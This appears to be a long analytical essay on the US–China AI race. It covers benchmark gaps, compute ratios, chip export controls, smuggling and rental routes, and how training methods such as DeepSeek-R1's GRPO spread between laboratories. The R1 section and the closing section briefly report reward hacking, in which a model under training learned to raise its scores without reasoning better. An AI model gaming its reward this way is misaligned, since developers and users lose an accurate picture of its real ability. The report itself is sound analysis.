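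Rankings usually use a model's highest effort setting, so they can overstate the American lead for customers on a tight budget. Claude Opus 5.5 gains 23 points on one index between its lowest and highest settings, but the cost per task rises from $0.98 to $10.04. At the lowest setting it would score 35, well below Kimi K3.1 Pro's 46. However, scaling01 points out that K3 needs more computation for reasoning than American models do, and most benchmarks don't measure this. In a conflict, a country with few chips could run fewer copies of such a model.

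### Near-parity in the summer and a wider gap in the autumn

The summer's claims of near-parity began in June, when admirers of GLM-5.2 in Silicon Valley compared its agentic abilities to those of Claude Opus 4.8. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) reports that Bloomberg's research arm found the gap on LiveBench had fallen from 9 per cent in May to 6 per cent in June, after averaging 10 to 15 per cent over the previous year. K3 followed in July and came third on the Intelligence Index, a combined score from the AI testing company Artificial Analysis.

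*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that GLM-5.3 and K3 both scored 60 on the Artificial Analysis index in August, three points below Claude Opus 5. In July, scaling01 had calculated that K3 was 1.2 to 1.6 months behind on this index, far less than on the ECI. People who rely on the Artificial Analysis index would have concluded that the lead was nearly over.

Epoch AI's data show a real but smaller change. In the table, the gap in months comes from Epoch's trend line, and the gap in points is measured from the best American model released by that date.

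| Chinese model | Release in 2026 | ECI score | Points behind | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 27 January | 148.2 | 6.9 | 7.3 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 20 April | 151.0 | 7.6 | 7.6 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 19 May | 153.6 | 8.2 | 6.4 |
| Kimi K3 | 16 July | 157.3 | 5.2 | 5.1 |

From Kimi K2.5 to K3, the best Chinese score rose at almost 20 points a year, compared with 14 for the American trend. Between early June and mid-August, American companies also released no model that beat Claude Fable 5 on the ECI, which made the gap in points look smaller. scaling01 suspects the companies were holding back their strongest models because the rules for releasing them were uncertain.

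Claims of convergence continued into October, when *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper China Daily, called a gap of around 3 per cent the lowest on record. On 27 October, Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced a new version of its index, with 60 per cent of the weight on tests whose questions or answers are not public. The gap between the top model and the best open one, which was Chinese, grew from 3 points to 12, with Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 and Kimi K3.1 Pro at 46. GLM-5.3, which had been very close to the top in August, scored 32, less than Anthropic's small Haiku 5.5.

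No model got worse that day, but the new index uses private tests, which remove some of the benefit of tuning, and gives more weight to long tasks and difficult science, in which Chinese models are weaker. The total score does not show how large each effect is. Artificial Analysis still chooses the weights by hand, which scaling01 objected to in the earlier version.

By late November, Claude Fable 5.2 had 65 points and Kimi K3.1 Pro had 47. The gap had grown from 3 points to 18 in about a month. Nine of the extra 15 points came from the new tests, and the other six came from American progress that China had not matched. Those six points are the better evidence that the lead was widening, but they reflect only one month and one new top American model.

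Tom's Hardware suggests that the lead could reach nine months. The projection assumes that tighter limits on distillation will slow Chinese developers, who are also finding American chips harder to rent. It starts from Mozilla's September estimate that open models were three to six months behind.

Converting the 18 points into months requires knowing when an American model first scored 47 on the new index. Artificial Analysis has also launched a Progress Index, which puts models released since November 2022 on one continuous scale, as the ECI does. If the lead is growing, the next Chinese flagship should be more than five months behind on such a scale when it comes out.

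## Compute and other assets that are hard to copy

A lasting lead depends on assets that rivals cannot easily copy. An asset can sustain a lead if frontier models depend on it, nobody can duplicate it like a file, and a rival would need years to build its own. Advanced chips meet all three conditions, as do the machines and memory used to make them. Model weights do not, because anyone who obtains them can copy them.

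### The assets compared

A country that can't make good AI chips can still buy, smuggle or rent them, so a lead in chips depends partly on how well the leader controls where they go.

Chipmaking machines are harder to get. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, builds the most advanced ones, which print circuits with extreme ultraviolet light. The American and Dutch governments have blocked their sale to China since 2019, according to 80,000 Hours. So SMIC, China's largest chip manufacturer, uses older machines. AI Futures Project judged that SMIC's process had lower yields and worse performance than the one used by TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes almost all of the world's advanced chips.

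AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor very quickly. Chinese companies can't make enough of it, and American rules have banned its sale to China since December 2024. Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, used Chinese-made memory in only about 16 per cent of its 2026 AI chips, and relied on stockpiles, smuggling or slower substitutes for the rest.

China's strength is electricity, which is hard to copy because power stations and grids take years to build. TIME reports that China has produced more energy than the United States since 2010. But spare electricity doesn't improve AI models without chips to use it, and AI Futures Project expects the United States to find enough power for its own chips through 2028. If China obtained many more chips, it could probably connect them to the grid sooner than the United States. Plentiful power also makes it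 easier to use inefficient chips.

China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of the revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, partly because it is hard to charge for a model that anyone can download. Revenue pays for new data centres, so this gap tends to persist. Still, a government can raise money much faster than it can build a chip industry. Beijing has already put tens of billions of dollars into AI and semiconductors, according to Anthropic, but it can't use that money to buy chips that companies are barred from selling to China.

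Data is a weak basis for a lead. Training text and reinforcement learning environments are files that several laboratories can buy. A company's records of how customers use its models are harder to obtain, but even Anthropic says China has plenty of data.

Know-how takes years to build, but people take it with them when they change jobs. Experience with particular hardware, however, loses much of its value when a laboratory changes chips. Most laboratories outside Google train on Nvidia chips using CUDA, Nvidia's software. DeepSeek had trained very good models that way, but it delayed a new one after failing to train it on Huawei's chips, according to Semafor's *DeepSeek delays new model over Huawei chip failure* (2025). It is now moving its code to CANN, Huawei's alternative to CUDA. Inc. Russia reported that the two companies announced joint work on software tools in September 2026 and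 that DeepSeek published some of the code. Other Chinese laboratories can use that code, so the software barrier will probably fall long before the manufacturing barriers.

### What the compute figures count

Estimates of the American advantage in compute run from 5 to 1 up to 50 to 1, mostly because they count different things.

| United States to China | What the figure counts | Where it comes from |
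|---|---|---|
| 5 to 1 | Advanced AI chips in each country, 2024 | AI Futures Project |
| About 9 to 1 | All AI compute in each country | Parrack |
| About 11 to 1 | All AI compute in each country, if the United States tightens its controls | A study cited by Anthropic |
| About 16 to 1 | Compute available to the top laboratories, including what Chinese ones rent abroad | IFP |
| 25 to 1 in 2026, 50 to 1 in 2027 | Yearly output of Nvidia compared with Huawei | An analysis cited by Anthropic |
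| About 50 to 1 | AI computing power that each country produces | 80,000 Hours |

The 11-to-1 figure is lower than IFP's 16 to 1 even though it assumes tighter controls, probably because it compares whole countries while IFP compares top laboratories. Top laboratories seem to have a larger share of the national total in the United States than in China.

The laboratories' chips are a stock built up over several years, while the figures for Huawei, 4 per cent of Nvidia's output in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027, compare annual production. The gap in production is wider than the gap in stocks because China adds American chips to its stock as well as its own. Anthropic's comparison also leaves out the chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves and those made by Huawei's Chinese competitors.

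These production figures measure only raw processing speed. Huawei's upcoming Ascend 950DT performs 2 quadrillion low-precision calculations a second, compared with 50 quadrillion for Nvidia's Rubin R200, according to Tom's Hardware. But its memory is only about five times slower, and memory speed often limits how fast a chip can run a finished model. Training also depends on fast links between chips. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* found that Huawei's newest network had less than half the bandwidth of Nvidia's, though Chinese hardware was catching up.

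Lin Junyang, then technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, told a conference that American laboratories had 10 to 100 times as much compute as Chinese ones, according to eWeek's *China's AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US*.

### Turning the ratio into months

An advantage in compute can be converted into time by asking how long ago the leader had as much effective compute as the follower has now. If the leader has R times as much, and its effective compute grows g-fold each year, then:

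months = 12 × ln(R) / ln(g)

According to ChinaTalk, IFP estimates that a 16-fold compute advantage should by itself produce a lead of about 13 months, based on how capabilities have risen with compute in the past. Putting both numbers into the formula gives a growth rate of about 13-fold a year.

That rate is plausible. In the *Meek Models* paper, the leader's effective compute grows 14-fold a year, which would make a 16-fold advantage equal to 12.6 months of growth. The agreement between the two estimates gives the rate some support, but they may rest on some of the same historical data.

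IFP's other results also fit the formula. IFP estimates that distillation cuts the 13-month lead by about half, which 80,000 Hours compares to giving Chinese companies four times as many chips. That would reduce the chip advantage from 16:1 to 4:1, which the formula converts to a 6.5-month lead.

Because the formula is logarithmic, even large changes in the ratio have modest effects on the lead. A policy that doubled the compute of Chinese laboratories would halve the American advantage to 8 to 1, which would shorten the compute-only lead by about 3.25 months, to about 9.75 months. Each further halving would remove another 3.25 months.

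The result is sensitive to the growth rate. If effective compute grew fivefold a year, a 16-fold advantage would amount to a lead of about 21 months. At thirtyfold, the lead would be less than ten months, because the leader would have had the follower's current compute more recently.

The formula also assumes that both countries use equally efficient algorithms. If American methods were twice as efficient, the lead would be 3.25 months longer. The formula leaves out copying, so its result can't be compared directly with the seven-month average that Epoch AI measured. Copying probably explains much of the difference between 13 months and seven, but some of it could be because extra chips help less than the formula implies.

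### Why a stock of chips does not last

Chips lose value even if they keep working. If computation per dollar improves 1.4-fold a year, the money that buys a chip today will buy nearly four times as much computation in four years. A country that stopped buying chips would soon fall behind. If the leader has 16 times as much compute as the follower but adds none, and the follower doubles its stock every year, the follower catches up in four years.

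Serving customers also uses compute that could go to research and training. Suppose an American laboratory has 16 units of compute and spends 60 per cent on customers, while a Chinese laboratory has one unit and spends 20 per cent. The American laboratory has 6.4 units left for research and training and the Chinese one has 0.8, so the American advantage falls from 16-to-1 to 8-to-1. Revenue from customers can buy more chips, but only if chips are available. Amazon says it won't have enough computing power to meet demand in 2026 or 2027.

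How a country divides its chips among projects also matters. AI Futures Project estimated that in 2024 the United States had about 75 per cent of the world's advanced AI chips and China had 15 per cent. Google, probably the largest American owner, had about 15 per cent, OpenAI had 5 to 10 per cent, and DeepSeek had barely 1 per cent. In the group's scenario, China concentrates 10 per cent of the world's chips in a single project, while the leading American project has 15 to 20 per cent. At IFP's growth rate, the national ratio of 5 to 1 would amount to a lead of about seven and a half months, but the ratio between the two projects, 1.5 or 2 to 1, would amount to a lead of only two or three months.

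Pooling chips may help China less now. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* reported in October 2026 that each of the American technology giants had more advanced chips than all its Chinese competitors combined. A pooled project would also have to connect chips of different makes in different places, and take chips from companies using them to serve customers.

A smaller stock of compute may still be enough to train one very good model. In *Chinese AI Will Match America's*, Lennart Heim of RAND compared compute to factory equipment. A company with few production lines can still build a flagship product, but only in small numbers and at a higher cost per unit. On this view, export controls limit the quality of a country's best model less than they limit how many models it can develop and how many people can use them. Heim's forecast that Chinese models would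 probably match American ones in 2025 was wrong on the Epoch Capabilities Index, but his analogy explains why a country with a huge advantage in chips can have only a short lead in models.

### How American chips reach China

80,000 Hours expects American chips to provide about two-thirds of China's AI computing power by the end of 2027. If Chinese laboratories depend on American chips to the same degree, losing all of them would increase the 16-to-1 advantage to 48 to 1. Under the formula, that would add about five months to the lead. No realistic policy would achieve this, since the United States can't take back chips already in China.

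Some of the chips arrive legally. The United States approved sales of Nvidia's H200 in January 2026, but Beijing told its AI companies to hold off on buying them to protect Chinese chipmakers. Chinese companies then bought more than a million Nvidia graphics cards, which are normally used for gaming and design and fall just under the export limits.

Other chips are smuggled. One network moved or tried to move at least $160 million in chips after replacing the Nvidia labels with labels from a made-up brand. In a larger case, federal prosecutors charged a co-founder of Supermicro, an American server maker, and two other people with diverting $2.5 billion in servers to China.

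Enforcement can reduce smuggling. When Washington threatened to restrict chip shipments to Malaysia, the Malaysian government began requiring permits for chip exports, and Chinese imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore fell by about 80 per cent. Better enforcement would also cost very little compared with a data centre. AI Futures Project cites a CNAS proposal for improvements costing $57 million, including $12 million for a register of chips and random inspections.

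Chinese companies have gained access to more top chips by renting them than by any other route. Tencent has a deal to use top chips from Oracle, and ByteDance runs a cluster of Nvidia's best chips in Norway, but most of the rented compute is in Southeast Asia. Dylan Patel, a chip analyst, said in ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION* in January 2025 that Malaysia had added about three gigawatts of data centre capacity in a few years, roughly as much as Meta had worldwide at the start of 2024. He attributed much of it to ByteDance and other Chinese companies.

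In 2025, four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia to train a model on about 300 rented servers. Sending the training data over the internet could have taken months, so each engineer carried a suitcase with 15 hard drives. They planned to fly home with the finished model. The chips never entered China, so the rules on selling chips to China did not stop the engineers from using them.

Despite these leaks, the controls have made compute more expensive. AI Futures Project estimated in 2025 that Chinese companies were paying about 60 per cent more for compute than they would have without the controls. A fixed budget therefore buys about three-eighths less compute, which converts to roughly two months under the formula.

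### The rental rule of November 2026

On 16 November 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export control agency, issued a rule against large-scale renting of chips. The rule came days after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned over his ties to a former head of Megaspeed, as ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access* (2026) reported. Megaspeed, a Singapore company, rents out chips in Southeast Asia to Chinese customers, and American officials suspect it of diverting chips to China. Huang returned as chief executive on 23 November, and the rule stayed in force.

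A supplier now needs a licence if it knows its advanced chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that gives a Chinese company access to more than a set amount of compute. According to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), the limit is equivalent to about 750 Nvidia H100s or H200s. If the servers in Malaysia held eight such chips each, as is usual, the four engineers were using more than three times that number.

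The rule also covers chips that are already abroad. A data centre that starts renting them to a Chinese company above the limit needs permission, as The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains. This also applies to rentals through an intermediary. If the data centre refuses to provide information about its customers, BIS will presume that the chip supplier knew of a prohibited use, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Suppliers also need licences to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the recipient has its headquarters in the United States and files monthly reports.

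The rule's effect depends largely on how BIS applies it. BIS will consider licence applications case by case, according to The Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026), so it could still approve many. The limit applies to one data centre or several linked ones, so a Chinese company could still rent smaller numbers of chips at unconnected sites. Those chips would be awkward to use for a large training run, which needs fast links, but they could be enough for experiments or for serving customers. The rule also exempts systems that recommend products or videos, and outsiders may find it hard to check what a rented chip is doing.

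American limits on selling chips to Chinese companies are much looser than the limit on renting to them. The H200 approvals reported earlier in 2026 would let about ten Chinese companies buy up to 75,000 chips each, a hundred times as many as a company can rent from one data centre without a licence. If Beijing allowed the purchases, they could make up for much of the compute that Chinese companies lose under the rental limit.

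The rule has already changed some plans. SBS, a South Korean broadcaster, reported that Moonshot had withdrawn from a $150 million deal to use Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre. Tom's Hardware relayed a report that data centres in the region now had spare capacity.

Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5, which has about 3 trillion parameters (adjustable numbers), in November 2026 but missed that date. The new rule can't have caused most of the delay so far, because it took effect only on 19 November and data centres already serving Chinese companies have 90 days to get a licence. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* quotes an unnamed source who blames the delay partly on American companies' safeguards against distillation. The rule could still push the release from the end of the year into early 2027 or later.

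Moonshot depends more on foreign data centres. It expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all access to them. A source said compute available in China couldn't make up the difference. If Moonshot were the only strong Chinese developer, and its models were no further behind on release day, doubling the interval would add about three months to China's average lag. Releases by other Chinese developers would reduce that. Moonshot is also looking for chips to rent in Europe.

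### Whether the controls speed up Huawei

Critics of export controls argue that the controls give Huawei a protected market and push Chinese engineers to solve problems they could otherwise avoid. Elly Rostoum, writing for CEPA, a Washington think tank, expects restrictions on chip sales to gain American companies only a few years. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, wants to sell China more chips so that its developers keep using American technology.

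Chinese companies are turning to domestic chips. The day after the rental rule took effect, MiniMax's chief executive told staff that the company would adopt Huawei and Alibaba chips faster. Alibaba's chief executive said that domestic chips would eventually support all of its training.

Scarcity has also encouraged more efficient software. According to Chan, Moonshot built Kimi K2 Thinking to store its weights in a compact 4-bit format, so it needs less memory to run. DeepSeek says V4.1 Flash needs a quarter as much high-bandwidth memory as its predecessor to hold working data while answering. But American laboratories can adopt efficient methods too, and they have more chips to use them on.

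More demand helps Huawei only if it can make more chips, and the evidence on production is much less favourable to the critics. SMIC still can't buy the best manufacturing equipment, and Chinese-made memory is scarce. Some of Huawei's earlier output didn't depend on Chinese factories. Heim estimated that Huawei had used a front company to obtain about 3 million chip dies (the pieces of silicon that do the computing) from TSMC, in breach of the controls. Together they had about as much computing power as a million Nvidia H100s. Huawei's progress up to that point therefore happened partly because the controls failed, rather than in response to them.

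The forecast that Huawei's output will fall from 4 to 2 per cent of Nvidia's also counts against the critics, though less strongly than it may appear. The percentage could halve even if Huawei's production grew, provided Nvidia's more than doubled. The forecast also relies on the companies' plans, and Anthropic, which cites it, has a commercial stake in the controls.

Beijing would probably support Huawei with or without American restrictions. It discouraged purchases of Nvidia's H200 when Washington was willing to allow sales, and in 2025 it warned companies against the weaker H20. Anthropic quotes an executive at a large Chinese cloud company who dismissed the idea that importing American chips would slow China's push for self-sufficiency. If he is right, selling more chips would give Chinese laboratories more compute now without slowing Huawei much.

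The critics' argument is stronger for bans on finished chips than for bans on chipmaking equipment and memory. A ban on Nvidia chips gives Huawei customers, while a ban on equipment limits how many of those customers Huawei can supply. Equipment bans also encourage China to develop its own machines, but that takes longer. AI Futures Project expected China to make significant numbers of its own AI chips in the early 2030s if enforcement stayed mediocre, and perhaps not until the late 2030s if the United States strictly enforced the controls and extended them to key equipment and components.

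## How research ideas spread

Better training methods can partly make up for a shortage of chips, and they are much easier to copy than chips. A laboratory can use a rival's methods without the rival's permission or hardware if it has a good enough description of them, and sometimes a hint is enough.

### How an idea leaves a laboratory

A new method usually becomes public in pieces. A research paper explains the idea and the evidence for it, and most AI researchers post their papers online as preprints, before other scientists have reviewed them. A technical report describes how a developer trained one particular model, sometimes down to the settings. Released code fills in details that papers leave out. Conference talks and blog posts give only an outline, but they often come months earlier.

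Graylin writes in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* that Chinese laboratories usually publish a detailed paper with each major model. Other knowledge spreads when researchers gossip or change employers.

Research ideas also spread, less obviously, through companies that sell reinforcement learning environments. An environment contains somebody's judgement about which tasks are worth training on and how to score them, so a second buyer benefits from that judgement too. A leading laboratory could ask for exclusive rights, but the supplier would charge more for them. Because the contracts are private, outsiders can't easily tell how much this trade helps followers. The buyer still has to do the training, and Epoch AI expects laboratories with little compute to need their own systems for running environments at scale.

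Just knowing that something works also helps. Epoch AI calls this a "four minute mile" effect, after the running barrier that many athletes broke once someone had shown it was possible. A research manager who knows that a rival's method works can commit staff and chips to it with much less fear that it will fail.

### Reasoning models, September 2024 to January 2025

On 12 September 2024, OpenAI announced o1, which writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) disclosed the general idea that reinforcement learning had improved the model's reasoning, and that results kept improving with more training and more time to think. On AIME, a maths exam for strong American high school students, o1 solved 74 per cent of the problems, compared with 12 per cent for GPT-4o. OpenAI also published several examples of the reasoning, so outsiders could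 see the kind of text they were trying to reproduce.

OpenAI did not disclose how it rewarded o1 during training, which problems it used or how much compute the training took. It showed users only a summary of the model's reasoning, citing "competitive advantage" as one reason. Willison, in *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models*, took this to mean that OpenAI didn't want rivals to train on the reasoning. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) still described the full technical details as proprietary 21 months later.

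Outsiders had to work out what OpenAI had not disclosed about o1. *O1 Replication Journey* (2024), published in October, describes an academic attempt to reproduce the model through repeated trials, using limited information. In December, *Scaling of Search and Learning* (2024) listed similar models from several companies, including Alibaba's QwQ and an early version of DeepSeek's R1, but the companies had not released their techniques. It also set out a roadmap for reproducing o1 with four components. One was search, in which the model explores many possible lines of reasoning and keeps the promising ones.

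DeepSeek released the finished R1 in January 2025, four months after OpenAI's announcement, with a paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), explaining how it trained the model. DeepSeek had tried search but gave up because it couldn't train a good enough model to guide the search. It had also tried a process reward model, a second model that scores each step of the reasoning. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) recounts that the researchers found it hard to define a step or judge whether it was correct. The model being trained also learned to get high scores without reasoning better, a problem called reward hacking.

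The method that worked was simpler. Software checked whether the final answer was right and in the required format, and ignored the quality of the reasoning. DeepSeek combined this with GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a training method its researchers had already published. The model writes 16 answers to the same question. If r is the reward for one answer, its advantage, A, is:

A = (r − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

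Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. Suppose a right answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and 4 of the 16 answers in the group are right. The mean score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.58. Comparing answers within the group uses less compute than the older standard method, which needs an extra model to estimate how well each answer should do.

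This method raised an experimental version, R1-Zero, from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent on AIME, slightly above o1's published score. But R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. DeepSeek fixed this in R1 by adding thousands of example answers and several more stages of training.

The method behind o1 spread faster than the model's full capability. No Chinese model matched the December 2024 version of o1 on the Epoch Capabilities Index until July 2025. OpenAI had probably finished o1 well before announcing it, so its rivals were further behind than the release dates suggest. But Epoch AI has heard by word of mouth that Anthropic reproduced the approach within about two weeks of the announcement. If that is true, a laboratory with strong researchers and plenty of compute needed little more than the announcement to reproduce the method.

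### AlphaFold 2

AlphaFold 2 is in one way a cleaner test of how far followers can get with an outline, because they had no access to the model and couldn't train on its outputs. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, built it to predict a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence. In 2020, it won CASP14, a blind test of such programs, by so much that the organisers declared the problem essentially solved (Fortune, 2021).

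DeepMind described the design at the CASP14 conference but did not publish the full method. From the talk, Baek, DiMaio and colleagues (2021), in *Accurate prediction of protein structures and interactions using a 3-track neural network*, listed five features to try in a program of their own:

- The network starts from the sequences of related proteins instead of statistics calculated from them.
- It uses attention, which can connect parts of a protein that are far apart in the sequence.
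- It passes information back and forth between two tracks, one for the sequence and one for the distances between amino acids.
- It adjusts the positions of atoms directly.
- Training adjusts every part of the network together, from the input sequence to the final shape.

The AlphaFold 2 talk left out the exact architecture, the formulas for scoring errors and several training techniques. Baek and colleagues, led by David Baker of the University of Washington, tried many ways of passing information around the network. Their best design added a third track, which AlphaFold 2 lacked, for three-dimensional coordinates. Their chips had too little memory to train on large proteins whole, so they used fragments totalling 260 amino acids.

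University of Washington researchers posted a preprint on their protein structure program, RoseTTAFold, in June 2021, according to GeekWire. Epoch AI puts the delay after AlphaFold 2 at about seven months. UW Medicine's announcement, *Accurate protein structure prediction now accessible to all*, said the researchers had "largely recreated" DeepMind's performance. That somewhat overstates the result, since Epoch AI read RoseTTAFold's average accuracy off a chart as about 80 per cent, compared with 90 per cent for AlphaFold 2. However, RoseTTAFold needed much less computing power. It could predict a structure in about ten minutes on one gaming graphics card, while DeepMind had reported using several chips for days.

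DeepMind published its paper and code on 15 July 2021, the day the peer-reviewed RoseTTAFold paper came out. Other scientists could now run AlphaFold 2 but still couldn't easily retrain it, because DeepMind had withheld the training code and data. The OpenFold project wrote its own training code and produced a model that performed nearly as well. On proteins from the next CASP, in 2022, it scored 73.8 to AlphaFold 2's 74.6, a difference within the margin of error, according to *OpenProteinSet*. Even then, OpenFold used DeepMind's original weights for one step because training everything from scratch would have cost too much. A rough copy of AlphaFold 2 had taken seven months, and a nearly equal one took well over a year.

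In both cases, the followers started from a strong position. The Washington laboratory's earlier program ranked second to AlphaFold 2 at CASP14, and DeepSeek already had GRPO and a good base model. An outline would probably have helped a laboratory without that experience much less. Both cases are also well known because the copying succeeded. A laboratory that tries and fails to reproduce a rival's method is less likely to publish a paper about it.

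### Ideas that start in China

DeepSeek's own methods have spread widely. Its multi-head latent attention (MLA) compresses the data a model stores about the text it has already processed, which reduces the memory needed to write an answer. Moonshot used MLA in Kimi K2, and the French company Mistral trained its first reasoning model with a modified version of DeepSeek's GRPO training method. Chan reports that Z.ai has adopted DeepSeek's sparse attention, which reduces the computation and memory needed for long texts.

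American frontier companies disclose too little for outsiders to know how many Chinese methods they use. Graylin argues that these companies quickly adopt advances from open Chinese models, so Chinese laboratories in effect do development work for their American competitors. He gives no measurements, but the claim is plausible because reading a paper takes little effort, and Epoch AI observes that large laboratories still follow the academic literature.

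An idea that helps everyone equally doesn't shorten the lead, and some ideas help the leader more. The Transformer, the network design behind most language models, saves a larger share of compute in larger training runs. Laboratories with fewer chips may be more willing to test risky ideas, since they lose less when a run fails. If they publish the ideas that work, larger laboratories can use them without taking the risk.

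### The "secret sauce" study

The two cases show that a method can spread within months, but not how much of AI progress developers share in this way. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, tried to measure it. They collected the training compute of 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, along with their scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam. They then fitted this equation:

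ln(y / (1 − y)) = β₀ + β·log₁₀(compute) + period + developer + remainder

Here y is the score, adjusted for guessing. The period term captures improvements that developers shared, and the developer term captures what one company does better or worse than others with the same compute. The remainder is what is specific to a single model. The estimate of β is 0.79, so ten times the compute would raise a score of 50 per cent to about 69 per cent.

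Dividing another term by β and raising 10 to the result converts it into compute. The period term for July 2024 to March 2025 is 0.69 higher than the one for the first year of data, so shared progress had made training about 7.5 times as efficient (10^(0.69/0.79)), a gain of roughly three- to fourfold a year. *Meek Models*, which Thompson also co-wrote, assumes a somewhat slower gain of 2.8-fold a year.

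All of this gain appears between the first period, which ended in September 2023, and the second, which ended in June 2024. The estimate for the third period is no higher than the second. This would fit a decline in sharing, but the margins of error are wide enough that it could easily be chance.

The differences between developers are larger. Compared with a group of small developers, Nvidia is an estimated 61 times as efficient, Microsoft is almost level with Nvidia, and DeepSeek is 2.3 times as efficient. These figures do not mean that one frontier laboratory is 61 times as efficient as another. The estimate for OpenAI is about 10 times, but the margin of error is so wide that OpenAI may have no advantage. The study therefore provides little evidence about the companies whose secrets matter most to the American lead.

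A company can get a high figure without having a secret technique. Mertens and colleagues count the use of teacher models as part of the developer term, but the calculation leaves out the compute used to train the teacher. A company that trains a small model on a stronger model's outputs will therefore look efficient.

At the frontier, compute matters much more than either kind of efficiency. It accounts for 77 per cent of the best model's performance in the first period and 88 per cent in the last. The top models' training compute grew about 5,000-fold between those periods. Mertens and colleagues had to rely on outside estimates for many closed models, but compute was still the main driver when they left those models out. They also excluded reasoning models because they lacked data on the compute used while answering. When they added back the ten they had removed, compute explained less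 of the progress at the frontier. Their results are therefore least informative about reasoning, the most important recent idea to spread.

Mertens and colleagues conclude that technology may spread more slowly than people often assume, because much of the efficiency gain appears to be proprietary. Their data support this only loosely, because each developer gets one average for the whole period, which cannot show how long any technique stayed with its inventor. Among models from the same developer, those at the 90th percentile turn compute into scores 41 times as efficiently as those at the 10th. Some of that gap comes from specialisation, but it may also mean that companies struggle to repeat their own best work, let alone someone else's.

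### Why copying takes time

A follower that knows a method still has to make it work with its own data, model and chips. Small settings can decide whether training succeeds. When DeepSeek trained R1, it used a setting called the clip ratio to limit how much a single update could change the model. It found that a low value hurt performance and a high one could make training unstable. DeepSeek published the value it used, but a laboratory with a different base model may have to search for its own.

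Two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, disclosed their spending on research compute when they went public in January 2026, which gives some idea of what this work costs. In an analysis for Epoch AI, *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimated how much of that spending went on the final training of released models.

| Company | Period | R&D compute | Share for final training | Amount left for other R&D |
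|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | $4.5 billion |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | $109 million |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | $189 million |

The rest went on work such as running experiments, generating training data and training models that the companies never released. If followers could copy what worked, they should need fewer experiments and spend a larger share on final training. MiniMax fits this prediction, but its share falls to about 12 per cent if its video models are excluded, and that figure is probably a little too low. Z.ai's share is close to OpenAI's. Denain and Wu consider the evidence inconclusive because they have only three companies and wide margins of error. Followers might also be saving a lot by copying and spending the savings on their own ideas.

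The new training run that follows the experiments might take three months. Research on other industries also suggests that firms benefit from copying but that it doesn't remove the leader's advantage. Epoch AI cites a finding that when other firms working on similar technology raise their research spending by 10 per cent, a firm's own market value rises by 2 to 3 per cent.

### What secrecy can protect

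Frontier companies publish less than they used to. OpenAI disclosed less about GPT-4 than about GPT-2, and it released o1 without a full technical report. Chan told Congress that American companies had pulled back from sharing their most advanced research as costs rose, though he gave no figures. The companies still publish some results, such as the safety test results and detailed benchmark scores in OpenAI's o1 announcement.

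The formula for converting compute into months gives a rough upper limit on what more secrecy could achieve. If effective compute grows 13-fold a year, a follower cut off from the whole 7.5-fold shared gain would be about nine months further behind. But this assumes the follower discovers none of the missing methods itself. DeepSeek and the Washington team each recovered much of what they lacked within months, so the real effect would probably be much smaller.

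Secrecy protects details better than it protects the main idea, because a company that sells a model shows everyone what the model can do. A company that kept the model internal would hide more but lose the revenue from selling it. OpenAI compromised with o1 by selling the model but hiding its raw reasoning, which made it harder for others to train on the model's outputs.

Withholding research works best against laboratories that can't make the same discoveries themselves, and the leading Chinese laboratories often can. If Chinese laboratories responded by publishing less, American companies would lose a free source of ideas. Chinese laboratories currently publish more of their methods than the American leaders do, so published research may help the United States at least as much as it helps China.

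Outsiders find it harder to check AI systems when companies withhold their methods. *AlphaFold predictions of fold-switched conformations are driven by structure memorization* examines whether AlphaFold 2 had memorised certain protein structures, which required knowing what was in its training data. DeepMind had not released that data, so the paper checked OpenFold's instead. Most frontier language models have no such substitute. Willison, who builds software on these models, called the hidden reasoning in o1 a big step backwards because he could no longer see how the model had handled his requests.

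Knowledge of how to make models safer is hard to separate from knowledge of how to make them more capable. OpenAI found that o1-preview gave safe answers to 93 per cent of difficult harmful requests, compared with 71 per cent for GPT-4o. It attributed some of the improvement to teaching the model to reason about its safety rules. Another company could copy that technique only if it also had a reasoning model. Publishing the full training method would have spread the safety benefit sooner, but it would also have spread the capability.

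Publishing failures may be a better trade-off than publishing working methods. DeepSeek's account of reward hacking warns other developers about one way models can appear to improve when they haven't. It also spares competitors some failed experiments, but it reveals less than a working method would.

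## What open weights give to followers

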